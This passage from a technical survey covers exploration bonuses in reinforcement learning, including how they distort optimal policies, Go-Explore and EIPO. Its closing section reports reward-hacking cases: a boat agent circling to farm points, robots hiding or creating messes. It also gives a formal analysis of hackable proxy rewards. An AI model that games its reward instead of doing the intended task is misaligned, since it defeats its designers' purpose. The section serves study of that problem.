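With α = 0.025, an agent that has just arrived next to the goal (n = 1) would earn bonuses of 0.0125, 0.0083 and 0.0063 for its next three steps on the square. After discounting, these add up to 0.027, while the delay reduces the discounted goal reward by 0.015. The agent therefore receives 1.012 for waiting three steps and 1 for going straight to the goal. A fourth step would add exactly as much bonus as it loses in goal reward. Each step after that would lose more than it adds, because the bonus keeps shrinking relative to the goal reward lost per step.

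Detours earn even more reward than waiting. A square that the agent hasn't visited in this episode gives the full 0.025, five times the penalty for a step. An agent that maximised the combined reward exactly would keep moving for more than a hundred steps, until it had spent about four steps on every square within easy reach. The trained agents took 62 steps, so they had not found the policy with the highest combined reward, and they did better at the task as a result. The best of the corrected bonuses reduced this to about 36 steps.

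In the first row of the table, the bonus for even an unvisited square is only half the return lost by taking the extra step, so the 1.4 extra steps must have another cause, such as incomplete learning or chance differences between training runs. Waiting loses less return further from the goal, because the agent is delaying a reward that it already discounts heavily. If we ignore the bonuses along the way, waiting would start to increase the agent's return about 138 steps from the goal in this setting, much further than the agent ever has to walk on this map.

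When the extra reward doesn't shrink, the agent may never finish its task. Lidayan and colleagues saw this in Mountain Car, where a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to reach a flag. Each step gives a reward of -1, and an episode ends at the flag or after 200 steps. They added a reward of four times the car's distance from the lowest point, so any step spent more than 0.25 away from that point gave a positive total reward. Early in training, the car got further up the slopes than it did without the added reward. Later it learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it would have ended the episode and stopped the added reward.

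### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that don't

Longer training may not remove the problem. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, count, curiosity and RND bonuses can change the optimal policy even though they usually shrink as the agent gets used to its surroundings.

A bonus that fades with visits can still favor a worse policy, partly because the fading can take longer than training. Suppose the agent gets a lifetime count bonus of 1/√N, with β = 1 and γ = 0.99. Delaying a reward of 1 by one step reduces its discounted value by 0.01, and the bonus for an extra step on a square exceeds that loss until the agent has visited the square almost 10,000 times. In an environment with a thousand squares, this takes about ten million steps, even if the agent spreads its visits evenly. The bonus also fades only where the agent goes. Rarely visited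 squares keep a high bonus, so late in training the agent may still earn more by leaving a good route than by following it.

Forbes and colleagues show the effect of a slowly fading bonus in a grid where the agent walks along the edge of a cliff to a goal. Reaching the goal gives 100, falling gives −100, and every other move gives −1. The best route takes 13 moves and earns 88. An agent without a bonus found it in about 500 episodes. An agent with an RND bonus needed about 4,000 to earn similar rewards, and it settled on a longer route. The researchers had set the predicting network to learn very slowly, because otherwise the bonus might have vanished and left nothing to test. Their result therefore shows what a persistent RND bonus can do, but it doesn't measure how often the bonus persists. Nothing in this grid is random, so slow fading explains the result better than the noisy TV problem,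 though the researchers call it a textbook case of that problem.

A designer can also shrink the bonus on a schedule. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* allows this by multiplying the bonus by a factor that falls over time. The designer then has to guess how long the agent will need to explore.

A bonus that resets every episode, like the one in DoorKey, never fades over training, so the agent always faces the same choice between finishing and wandering. More training can only teach it to choose whichever earns more combined reward.

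Bonuses for randomness don't fade either. Lidayan and colleagues show this with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10 whenever the agent pulls it. Nothing else changes, so the best policy for the task is to find that lever and pull it forever. They gave a deep Q-learning agent (one that estimates Q with a neural network) a bonus of ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls. This bonus is zero if those pulls were all of the same lever and highest if they were all of different levers.

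The next table gives the average reward per step for an agent that repeats a fixed pattern, with entropy calculated using natural logarithms. Each pull that doesn't go to the paying lever goes to a different lever.

| Pulls of the paying lever in every ten | Task reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.3 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
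| 0 | 0 | 23.0 | 23.0 |

The pattern in the table with the highest combined reward uses the task-reward lever once in ten pulls and gives up nine tenths of the task reward. The agent in the experiment could not plan such a rotation, because it observed the same state at every step and had no record of its recent pulls. It went back and forth between the task-reward lever and the others. This gave it more combined reward but less task reward than staying with the task-reward lever would have.

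Lidayan and colleagues also tested a bonus based on a potential, the number of different levers the agent had tried. With γ = 0.9 and 40 levers tried, pulling a new lever gives 0.9 × 41 − 40 = −3.1, and pulling an old one gives −4. The agent therefore had a small incentive to try new levers, and it tried more of them than an agent with no bonus, which explored only through occasional random pulls. Once it stopped finding new levers, the bonus was the same for every pull and no longer affected its choice. It ended up pulling the rewarded lever at every step. The results are averages over 32 runs.

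Prediction error has the same weakness as entropy when the environment is random. In another test by Lidayan and colleagues, eight states form a row and only the last gives a task reward of 1. Near the start, the agent can "watch TV", which moves it at random between two states. The bonus is η/2 times the error in predicting the number of the next state. Whichever of the two states the agent predicts, the error is 1 in half of the steps on average, so watching earns an average of η/4 per step, however long the agent has watched.

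An episode lasts eight steps and the last state is seven steps away, so the agent can collect the task reward at most twice. With η = 4, it can instead watch the television for seven steps and earn an average of 1 per step. When η was 4 or higher, the trained agent reliably chose the television and earned almost no task reward.

Some entropy rewards have optimal policies that hardly look like exploration. In a three-state example from Viteri and colleagues, the reward is the entropy of the states the agent visits. Every optimal policy goes to a randomly chosen state that reveals nothing about the environment and stays there, so the variety in visited states comes from differences between runs.

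### Three bonuses on five maps

These examples use small environments and often a bonus large enough to cause problems. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues looked for changes in behaviour under more ordinary conditions. They trained agents on five MiniGrid maps with a count bonus, an entropy bonus, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or no bonus. They also tested a corrected version of each bonus, which later in the episode subtracts all the reward it added, so the task's optimal policy stays the same. They ran each of the seven agents ten times per map.

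Some of the maps were chosen because agents can learn them without a bonus, which provides normal behaviour for comparison. The task reward is higher when the agent reaches the goal sooner.

| Map | No bonus | Uncorrected bonus | Corrected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8x8 (key, door, goal) | 8 of 10 runs succeed | Count and curiosity reach the top reward sooner; entropy succeeds in 8 of 10 | Slower than uncorrected, but entropy ends up better |
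| Empty-16x16 (one open room) | Learns the task | Slightly faster, except curiosity | Similar or better returns |
| FourRooms (random start and goal) | Higher return than most agents with a bonus | Lower on average for all three | Lower for count and curiosity |
| RedBlueDoors-8x8 (two doors in order) | 8 of 10 runs succeed | Count and curiosity succeed in all runs; entropy settles on a poor policy | Curiosity succeeds in all runs; count and entropy come close to the best policy in 7 of 10 |
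| DoorKey-16x16 | No run succeeds | Count succeeds in 4 of 10, the others in none | Count succeeds in 6 of 10, the others in none |

In FourRooms, a bonus made agents worse at a task they could learn without it, although the count and corrected curiosity agents were only slightly worse. The agents with a bonus covered about as much of the map as the one without, even though extra exploration should be useful when the goal moves between episodes. In recordings on a sample map, the entropy and curiosity agents lingered in and around the starting room. The researchers conclude that the bonus probably distracted the agents from the goal.

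They also measured how much each bonus changed where the agent spent its time. For ten random versions of each map, they ran the trained agents for 5,000 steps and recorded the share of time spent on each square. They left out the large DoorKey map because most agents had not learned it. The policy divergence is the sum, over all squares, of the absolute difference between an agent's share and that of the agent without a bonus. It is 0 if the shares match on every square and 2 if the agents have no square in common. Each table cell gives the divergence for the uncorrected bonus, then for the corrected one.

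| Bonus | DoorKey-8x8 | Empty-16x16 | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors-8x8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.99 → 0.55 |
| Curiosity | 0.31 → 0.49 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

The correction increased the divergence in seven of the twelve pairs. This is consistent with the theory because the guarantee applies to optimal policies, which these agents may not have reached. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues note that training may end long before the guarantee has any visible effect.

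The study also doesn't report the divergence between two agents trained without a bonus, so it is unclear how much of each figure in the table is ordinary variation between runs. That variation could be large. On two of the maps, two of the ten runs without a bonus failed, and a failed run spends its time in different places from a successful one. In the empty room, an agent that follows the top wall and then the right wall needs only one turn fewer than an agent that follows the left wall and then the bottom wall. The two routes share only their first and last squares, so the divergence between these agents would be close to 2 even though they perform almost equally well.

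The highest figure in the table, 0.99, gives another reason for doubt. It is for the entropy bonus on RedBlueDoors, where the researchers set β to 0.000001. With six actions, entropy is at most about 1.79, so with γ = 0.99 the bonus could add at most 1.79 × 0.000001/0.01, or about 0.0002, to the discounted return. Even in FourRooms, where β was ten times as large, the limit is about 0.002. A policy that maximised the combined reward would give up hardly any task reward for that. All the agents, including the one without a bonus, also had a standard entropy term in their training with a weight of 0.0005. Unless the software enlarged the bonus before adding it, the policy that maximised the combined reward was practically the same as without the bonus, so the entropy agent's poor result on RedBlueDoors must come from variation between runs or from some effect on learning.

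This doesn't apply to the count bonus, which had β = 1 on three of the maps, including FourRooms. There, it may well have changed which policy had the highest total reward, bonus included, for much of training. But behaving differently from the agent without a bonus isn't always a fault. On RedBlueDoors, the researchers judged the count and curiosity agents to be closer to the ideal route than the agent without a bonus. Overall, they found that a bonus improved the final behaviour in more cases than it worsened it. They judged this by looking at plots of the agents' movements, and they had tuned β by hand for each map.

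### When a bonus is harmless

A bonus leaves the optimal policies alone if, from any given situation, its expected total is the same whatever the agent does next. The potential rule achieves this by making the payments cancel. Forbes and colleagues extend the condition to potentials that depend on anything at all, including the agent's whole training history. If the episode ends at step N, what remains of the shaping rewards after step t is

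γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t,

and the optimal policies stay the same if the expected value of this difference doesn't depend on the action the agent takes at step t.

A bonus that depends only on the state can still change the optimal policy. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) offers a proof that it can't, but the proof is wrong because the agent's policy determines which states it visits and therefore how much bonus it collects. For example, a small fixed bonus for standing next to the goal can add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal, like the reward for touching the ball in the soccer example.

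A bonus can also be too small to matter. If it is never negative and never exceeds F_max, its discounted total lies between 0 and

βF_max/(1 − γ).

A policy that maximises the combined reward can't fall short of the best task return by more than this amount, because the bonus could not make up a larger difference. If every policy that isn't optimal for the task falls short by more than that, none of them can maximise the combined reward. But the limit is often too loose to be useful. When the agent is next to the goal, waiting one step reduces the task return by only 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.995 and F_max = 1, the limit rules out waiting only if β is below 0.000025.

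*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) uses a simpler test for an extra reward ε that an agent gets for returning to squares it already knows. The value of collecting ε forever, ε/(1 − γ), must be less than 1, the reward for completing the task. In one of the paper's mazes, ε is about 0.0008 and γ is 0.995, so this value is only about 0.16. The test also rules out waiting next to the goal, because waiting for a fixed reward increases the agent's return only if ε/(1 − γ) is above 1.

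They conclude that the optimal policy is unchanged, but this is slightly too strong. If two routes are equally short, the extra reward can still make the agent prefer the one with more familiar squares. The test also compares ε with the reward for a goal that the agent is certain to reach immediately. An agent that is far from the goal or likely to fail has less expected reward to lose.

Bonuses that fade can be harmless in the long run. If a bonus depends on lifetime visit counts over a fixed, finite set of states, its average per step approaches zero as the number of steps grows without limit. After 10,000 visits to a single state, the average of 1/√N is about 0.02. An agent that maximizes only its long-run average reward therefore gains nothing by giving up task reward for the bonus. But most agents discount future rewards, so a bonus available now can outweigh a reward that comes later.

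For these agents, Lidayan and colleagues prove a result about bonuses of the form γΦ′ − Φ, where the potential Φ has an upper limit and never falls during training, such as the number of different levers tried. Because of the limit, for any small number there is a point in training after which the potential rises by less than that number in total. If the agent then adopts a policy that maximises the combined reward, that policy's task return is within that number of the best possible. The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. If one ends early, the agent has to receive the remaining shaping rewards at its last step.

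A bonus is also harmless if the policies that are optimal for the task collect as much of it as any policy can. Malegaonkar and colleagues prove that this is true of bonuses computed from the agent's observations in a memory task called TinyReproduce. The agent sees ten symbols, one after another, and then has to repeat them in reverse order. The first mistake ends the episode. The agent's actions don't affect which symbols it sees, and the screen stays the same while it answers. It can therefore influence the bonus only by making the episode last longer, which requires correct answers. As long as the bonus is never negative, perfect recall earns the most task reward and the most bonus.

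In the experiments, which tested two such bonuses and six kinds of network, no bonus changed the success rate on this task by as much as 0.08. This result depends on the agent having no control over what it sees, which is rare in tasks where people would want an exploration bonus. It also doesn't cover bonuses based on the agent's actions. For example, an entropy bonus would reward the agent for varying its answers, even though only one answer at each step is correct.

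## How a bonus can disturb learning even when the best policy is unchanged

An added reward can leave the task's best policy unchanged and still keep the agent from learning it. Training changes a policy in small updates based on the agent's experience so far, and an added reward can push those updates in the wrong direction. Malegaonkar and colleagues show this with a penalty. In their MysteryPath task, the agent must find an invisible path across a grid, and a step off the path resets its position. Finishing the path gives a reward of 1, and they subtracted 1/128 for every step off it. An agent that makes 20 wrong steps loses only about 0.16, so finding the path still yields far more reward than giving up.

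The five kinds of network with a memory finished the path in 14% to 20% of test episodes without the penalty, and in none with it. Wrong steps are common and success is rare early in training, so the agents settled on avoiding the penalty. An exploration bonus fixed the problem here, and the two best networks then succeeded in 55% to 59% of episodes. But exploration bonuses can themselves stall learning.

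### Losing track of a frontier

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) suggests two reasons why agents with exploration bonuses get stuck. In detachment, the agent loses track of a promising area before fully exploring it. In derailment, the agent's own random actions stop it from returning to such an area.

Their example of detachment is an agent that starts between two mazes. Adding numbers to the example shows why the bonus doesn't lead the agent back. Suppose a hall opens onto a western and an eastern corridor, each with ten rooms like those of the ten-room maze, where a wrong door ends the attempt. The only task reward is 1, for leaving the last western room by the correct door. The agent also gets a lifetime count bonus of 1/√N, with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

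The agent first learns its way through six western rooms. Then a random action in the hall takes it east, where every room is new, and it explores that corridor to the end. It has now entered each of the six western rooms and all ten eastern rooms about 400 times, so another visit to any of them gives a bonus of only 0.05. The last four western rooms would still give a bonus of 1. But the agent's network has trained on eastern rooms for so long that it has lost what it learned about the western doors, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and the agent now chooses between those doors at random.

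| What the agent does | Expected return, bonus included |
|---|---|
| Goes west and takes the correct door every time | 0.55 |
| Goes east and takes the correct door every time | 0.03 |
| Goes west and picks doors at random | 0.01 |

Going west to the exit is the best policy with or without the bonus, but the agent can no longer carry it out. Of the two things it can do, going east earns more. If 5% of its actions are random, it turns west in one attempt out of 40. When it does, it guesses its way through all six rooms one time in 64, so it gets back to the unexplored rooms about once in 2,560 attempts.

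Ecoffet and colleagues point out that letting the bonus grow back would not solve this, because the same process could repeat indefinitely. Resetting the count at every attempt would not solve it either, because the eastern route would then earn 0.65 each time, while picking western doors at random would earn 0.18. The agent could keep training on stored experience from the west, but the store would have to be large enough to hold that experience until the agent needed it.

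### Failing to get back

Derailment can happen even when the agent remembers the way back to the frontier. A bonus only rewards new states after the agent has reached them, so most agents find them through random actions, which they take throughout the attempt. Suppose the frontier lies 100 choices from the start, and at each one the agent must pick the right door out of two. If a share ε of its actions is random, half of those are wrong, and it reaches the frontier with probability (1 − ε/2)¹⁰⁰. To go further, it then has to try a door that its policy doesn't favour.

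| Share of random actions | Reaches the frontier | Tries the other door once there | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 38,000 | 10% | 1 in 380,000 |
| 5% | 8% | 2.5% | 1 in 500 |
| 2% | 37% | 1% | 1 in 270 |
| 1% | 61% | 0.5% | 1 in 330 |

No fixed share does much better than 2%. An agent that went back without random actions and then chose at random would do both in half of its attempts.

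Many designers have the agent take many random actions early in training and fewer later. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, explain why this doesn't help with distant states. The agent can reach those states only once it takes few random actions, and by then it takes too few to explore from them. A reward for policy entropy has the same problem, because it encourages randomness along the whole route.

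Their evidence for derailment comes from a simulated robot arm that has to put an object on one of four shelves. An agent with a count bonus earned no task reward in a billion frames. In all 20 runs, it touched the object with one side of the gripper and grasped it with both sides at least once. But in 18 runs it grasped the object less than a tenth as often as it touched it, although grasping led to some of the highest bonuses. This fits derailment, but the comparison didn't vary the amount of random action. Grasping is also hard to learn, so the low counts could mean that the agent never learned to control its gripper well enough.

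### Remembering and returning

Go-Explore, the method that Ecoffet and colleagues built in response, keeps an archive of the situations the agent has reached and the best route found to each. The agent repeatedly chooses an entry from the archive, returns to it, explores from there, and adds anything new. This would avoid both problems in the two-corridor example. Room six in the west would stay in the archive however long the agent spent in the east, and the agent would arrive there before taking any random actions.

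For Atari games, the method shrinks each image to a coarse grey thumbnail and treats images with the same thumbnail as one entry. After returning, the agent takes 100 mostly random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time to keep moving in one direction. The first version returns by loading a saved game state. The routes it finds may therefore work only by luck, so in a second phase the method trains a policy to reproduce the best ones reliably. This policy averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier agent under comparable test conditions. On *Pitfall!* it averaged 6,954, where earlier agents had not scored above zero.

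Go-Explore could load saved games, a large advantage that the agents with bonuses didn't have. A later version instead trains a policy to return to a chosen entry in its archive. It scored 97,728 on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 20,093 on *Pitfall!*, but a designer had chosen to have the archive record the character's position and room and, in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the keys it held. The robot experiment is fairer in this respect, since the agent with the count bonus used the same description of the state as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found far more states there with a fiftieth of the training, although it could still reload them.

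### A reward that changes while the agent learns

A bonus that shrinks with experience also changes the value the critic is trying to estimate. Suppose a critic estimates the bonus in one room by averaging every bonus it has received there. If the bonus on the Nth visit is 1/√N, the average after 100 visits is 0.186, but the next bonus is only about 0.1. The estimate stays nearly twice as high as the current bonus, however long the critic trains. A critic that relies mostly on recent rewards tracks the bonus more closely, but it discards useful information about the task reward, which hasn't changed.

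Separate critics for the two rewards, as in RND, ease this conflict because each critic can learn in the way that suits its reward. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also used separate critics in their MiniGrid experiments, but the agent still had a single policy, which had to increase the sum of both returns. An agent that has just found the exit of a maze needs to practise the route, but the bonus still rewards it for visiting rooms it hasn't seen.

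Malegaonkar and colleagues found signs of such interference when the task reward was already informative. In MysteryPath, they gave agents a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress, then added one of two bonuses. E3B, which at every step rewards observations unlike earlier ones in the same episode, lowered the success rate of four of the five networks with a memory. RetNet's rate, for example, fell from 75% to 61%. With NovelD, which rewards only first visits to unfamiliar places, RetNet reached 78%. However, neither bonus is derived from a potential, so E3B may also have changed which policy was best.

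### Sixty Atari games

How often a bonus does harm depends on the tasks. Most early work tuned its bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where they greatly improved performance. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested whether those gains carried over to other Atari games. They added each of four bonuses separately to Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to deep Q-learning. The bonuses were RND, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and pseudo-counts from two density models, CTS and PixelCNN. For comparison, they also trained Rainbow without a bonus, using either occasional random actions (ε-greedy) or NoisyNets, which adds learned noise to the network's weights.

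Each agent played 60 games for 200 million frames, with five runs per game and "sticky actions" throughout. The researchers tuned the bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge* and kept the rest of the agent unchanged. The table shows average scores on that game and the six others that Bellemare and colleagues had classed as the hardest to explore.

| Game | ε-greedy | RND | CTS counts | PixelCNN counts | Curiosity Module | NoisyNets |
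|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Pitfall! | −5 | −2 | −7 | −11 | −36 | −16 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.9 |

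Except on *Montezuma's Revenge*, no bonus gave a clear advantage on these games, and on *Gravitar* all four did worse than ε-greedy, which just takes occasional random actions. Over all 60 games, RND's average score was higher than ε-greedy's on 25, lower on 34 and equal on one. Some of the losses were large, as on *Chopper Command*, where RND scored 2,675 and ε-greedy scored 12,578. NoisyNets beat ε-greedy on 44 games.

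Taïga and colleagues checked whether tuning on a single game was to blame by retuning RND and the CTS counts on five other games. Results outside those five hardly improved, though this was a weak test for RND because the new search produced the same β as the old one. They also extended training to a billion frames on a smaller set of games. On the hard games in that set, scores mostly levelled off or fell, and only RND on *Montezuma's Revenge* improved.

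They suggest that Rainbow may already provide some of the benefit of a bonus. It stores its experience and replays the most surprising parts more often, so it can learn from a rare event without encountering it again. The study also tested the bonuses without the other improvements their inventors had used, such as RND's separate critic, so the results show what these bonuses add to a strong agent by themselves. The original methods as a whole might have done better. Scores alone can't show whether a bonus changed the best policy or only made it harder to learn.

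*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* again found that different bonuses scored about the same on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The scores differed only when the researchers made the controls more random, and then a count-based bonus did better than RND. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) shows that results from one game may not hold in other environments. RND, whose bonus depends on the agent's whole lifetime, did well on *Montezuma's Revenge* and badly in Habitat, a simulator of realistic indoor scenes. E3B, whose bonus resets each episode, did the opposite. Multiplying the two bonuses nearly matched RND on the game and beat it in Habitat, but did worse than E3B there.

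### Training a separate policy for the task

If one policy can't serve both purposes well, an agent can train two. An exploring policy collects experience and maximises R + βF, while a task policy learns from the same experience but maximises only R. The bonus then affects the task policy's data but not its objective. However, the task policy learns mostly from situations the exploring policy chose. If the exploring policy stops seeking out the exit, the task policy gets few chances to correct its mistakes near it. The learning method must also be able to learn from another policy's actions. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues mention this requirement for Action Guidance, a two-policy method tested on a small strategy game.

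Never Give Up, a method from 2020, trains a family of policies in one network, with bonus weights from zero upwards. Hou and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description, and it earned no task reward on *Montezuma's Revenge* in 50 million steps. That result is weak evidence about its potential, because the method needs days of training and they ran it no further. Its successor, Agent57, outperformed humans on every game in the standard Atari set, though Ecoffet and colleagues note that Agent57 was tested under easier, mostly deterministic conditions.

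*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compared several agents on 61 Atari games. One of them, Decoupled-RND, was adapted from earlier work and has two policies, with a penalty that keeps the exploring policy close to the task policy. A run of Decoupled-RND beat a run of an agent trained on task reward alone about half the time. On the games where plain RND beat the task-reward agent, Decoupled-RND averaged only 1.5 times that agent's score, while RND averaged 385 times. RND's average is so high because the task-reward agent scores almost nothing on some of these games. The penalty may have kept the exploring policy too close to a task policy that had learned nothing useful. The original version of the method might have done better.

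### EIPO: adjusting the bonus during training

Chen and colleagues' own method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), also has two policies, but it uses the task policy to decide how much the bonus should count. It starts from a constraint. Among all policies, the agent should find the one with the highest R + βF, subject to

J(mixed policy) = max J,

where J is the task return, and the mixed policy is the one trained on both rewards. The bonus may then only decide between policies that are equally good at the task.

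The agent doesn't know the maximum on the right, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its return as an estimate. It also replaces the strict constraint with a multiplier α, which can't be negative. The mixed policy now maximises the return from

(1 + α)R + βF.

Relative to the task reward, the bonus has a weight of β/(1 + α), so a larger α means a weaker bonus. After a round of training, EIPO updates the multiplier:

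α ← α − step size × [J(mixed policy) − J(task policy)].

Suppose α is 0.5, the step size is 0.1, and the mixed policy earns 6 points where the task policy earns 8. The bonus seems to be hurting performance, so α rises to 0.7 and the weight of the bonus falls from 0.67β to 0.59β. If the mixed policy earns 9 points instead, α falls to 0.4 and the weight rises to 0.71β. The weight cannot exceed β, so EIPO can restore a bonus it has suppressed but can't raise it above the designer's original setting.

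In EIPO, the task policy and the mixed policy take turns playing, and while one plays, the other learns from the results. EIPO swaps their roles when the current arrangement stops bringing improvement, because swapping after every update gave worse results. Since each policy learns from the other's experience, EIPO also limits how far the two can move apart in an update.

Chen and colleagues trained each agent at least five times per game. The table gives the probability that a run of one agent scores higher than a run of another on the same game, averaged over all 61 games.

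| Agent | Beats task reward alone | Loses to EIPO |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | – | 0.65 |
| RND, fixed β | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| RND, task reward rescaled | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| RND, rescaled, with β changing on a schedule | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Decoupled-RND | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| EIPO with RND | 0.65 | – |

The 0.49 for plain RND agrees with what Taïga and colleagues found using a different learning algorithm. EIPO did better than every alternative, though part of its lead over plain RND comes from rescaling the task reward, which helped even without EIPO. On the hard games, where RND beats task reward alone, EIPO was about level with rescaled RND (436 against 427, with very wide error margins), so its advantage on other games didn't come from doing worse on these. In six games, the researchers also searched for the best fixed β for each, and EIPO still did better.

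They attribute this to the changing weight. In most games α rose during training, so the agent moved from exploring towards the task. In *Carnival* α fell, and the score jumped near the end. But the change was small in a test maze where randomly placed dots distracted the RND agent from the goal. There α stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.56, so the weight of the bonus varied only between about 0.68β and 0.64β. EIPO still scored higher than both RND and task reward alone. The small change in weight probably can't explain that result by itself, and taking turns at collecting experience may have helped as much.

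EIPO doesn't guarantee the best policy for the task. Its constraint refers to the highest possible task return, but the method only measures the return its own task policy has learned to earn. It also estimates the difference in task return between its two policies from one policy's experience, which is reliable only while the two behave alike. The starting value of α and the step size may need tuning for each type of bonus, since the gains were less consistent when the researchers replaced RND with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. EIPO also doesn't protect against detachment. An agent that has lost its way back to the western corridor earns no task reward with either policy, so the difference is zero and α doesn't change, even though there is still an exit to find.

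## When collecting the bonus counts as reward hacking

An agent that lingers beside the goal to collect its bonus raises the reward it optimises but does worse at its task. Researchers often call this reward hacking. They also use the term for an agent that watches static and for one that exploits a badly designed game score, although the three problems have different causes and need different remedies.

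### A robot, a boat and a definition

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave an influential early account of reward hacking, in which an easy solution satisfies the wording of an objective but not its purpose. For example, an office robot rewarded for seeing no messes can close its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up messes can make new ones to clean up.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" traces reward hacking to several general causes. One is Goodhart's law, by which a measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions stops tracking it once an agent optimises the measure. For example, the amount of bleach a robot uses may be a good sign of how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. Another cause is that the reward comes from a sensor or program that the agent may be able to interfere with.

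OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play *CoastRunners*, a video game in which players race boats around a course but score points by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The boat circled like the bicycle, but it was collecting the task reward itself rather than a reward added to the task.

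Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a formal definition. It needs a true reward, a proxy reward and a set of policies. The two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π),

where J is a policy's expected return. Changing from π to π′ then improves the proxy return and worsens the true one. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable.

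In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic then has a higher proxy return than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, but a lower true return, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, no two choices of rooms produce such a reversal.

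### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

That last proxy is safe only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose one robot tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails. Its expected return is 0.5 under both rewards. Another robot always cleans only the kitchen, which earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The first robot therefore scores higher on the proxy, although the second earns twice as much true reward.

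Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens almost always. Their theorem covers the set of all stationary policies, which choose each action from the current state alone, possibly at random. A reward function is trivial if every policy in the set has the same return under it, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order. In any finite environment where the agent can reach every state, if two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable on this set, they are equivalent. The paper's abstract says that one reward function in an unhackable pair must be constant, which leaves out the equivalent pairs.

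The theorem is so strong because the return is linear in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Let μ(s, a) be the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Then

J = Σ R(s, a) · μ(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. The policy determines only the frequencies μ, and the reward function supplies fixed weights. Each reward function therefore has a single direction, the same everywhere in the space of frequencies, in which its return rises fastest. A policy that gives every action some probability can shift its frequencies slightly in any direction the environment allows. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ at all, some shift raises one return and lowers the other.

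The loss can be small, though. If the angle between the two directions is θ, a step along their difference raises the proxy return at sin(θ/2) times its maximum rate and lowers the true return at the same fraction of its own maximum rate. For an angle of 10 degrees, that fraction is about 9%.

Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds when we consider only policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, because these policies can still vary in every direction. But for any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all have the same visit frequencies, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward.

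### The bonus as part of a proxy

In the terms of this definition, R + βF is a proxy for R. Suppose an agent in a maze can follow three policies, with these returns:

| Policy | Task return | Bonus return | Total, β = 0.05 | Total, β = 0.12 | Total, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the exit | 0.90 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Looks into side rooms, then exits | 0.80 | 2 | 0.90 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
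| Wanders and rarely exits | 0.10 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 1.30 |

With β = 0.05, the combined reward ranks the three policies in the same order as the task reward, so it is unhackable on these policies. With β = 0.12, it ranks the detour through the side rooms first, which lowers task return by 0.10. With β = 0.2, it completely reverses the task reward's ranking.

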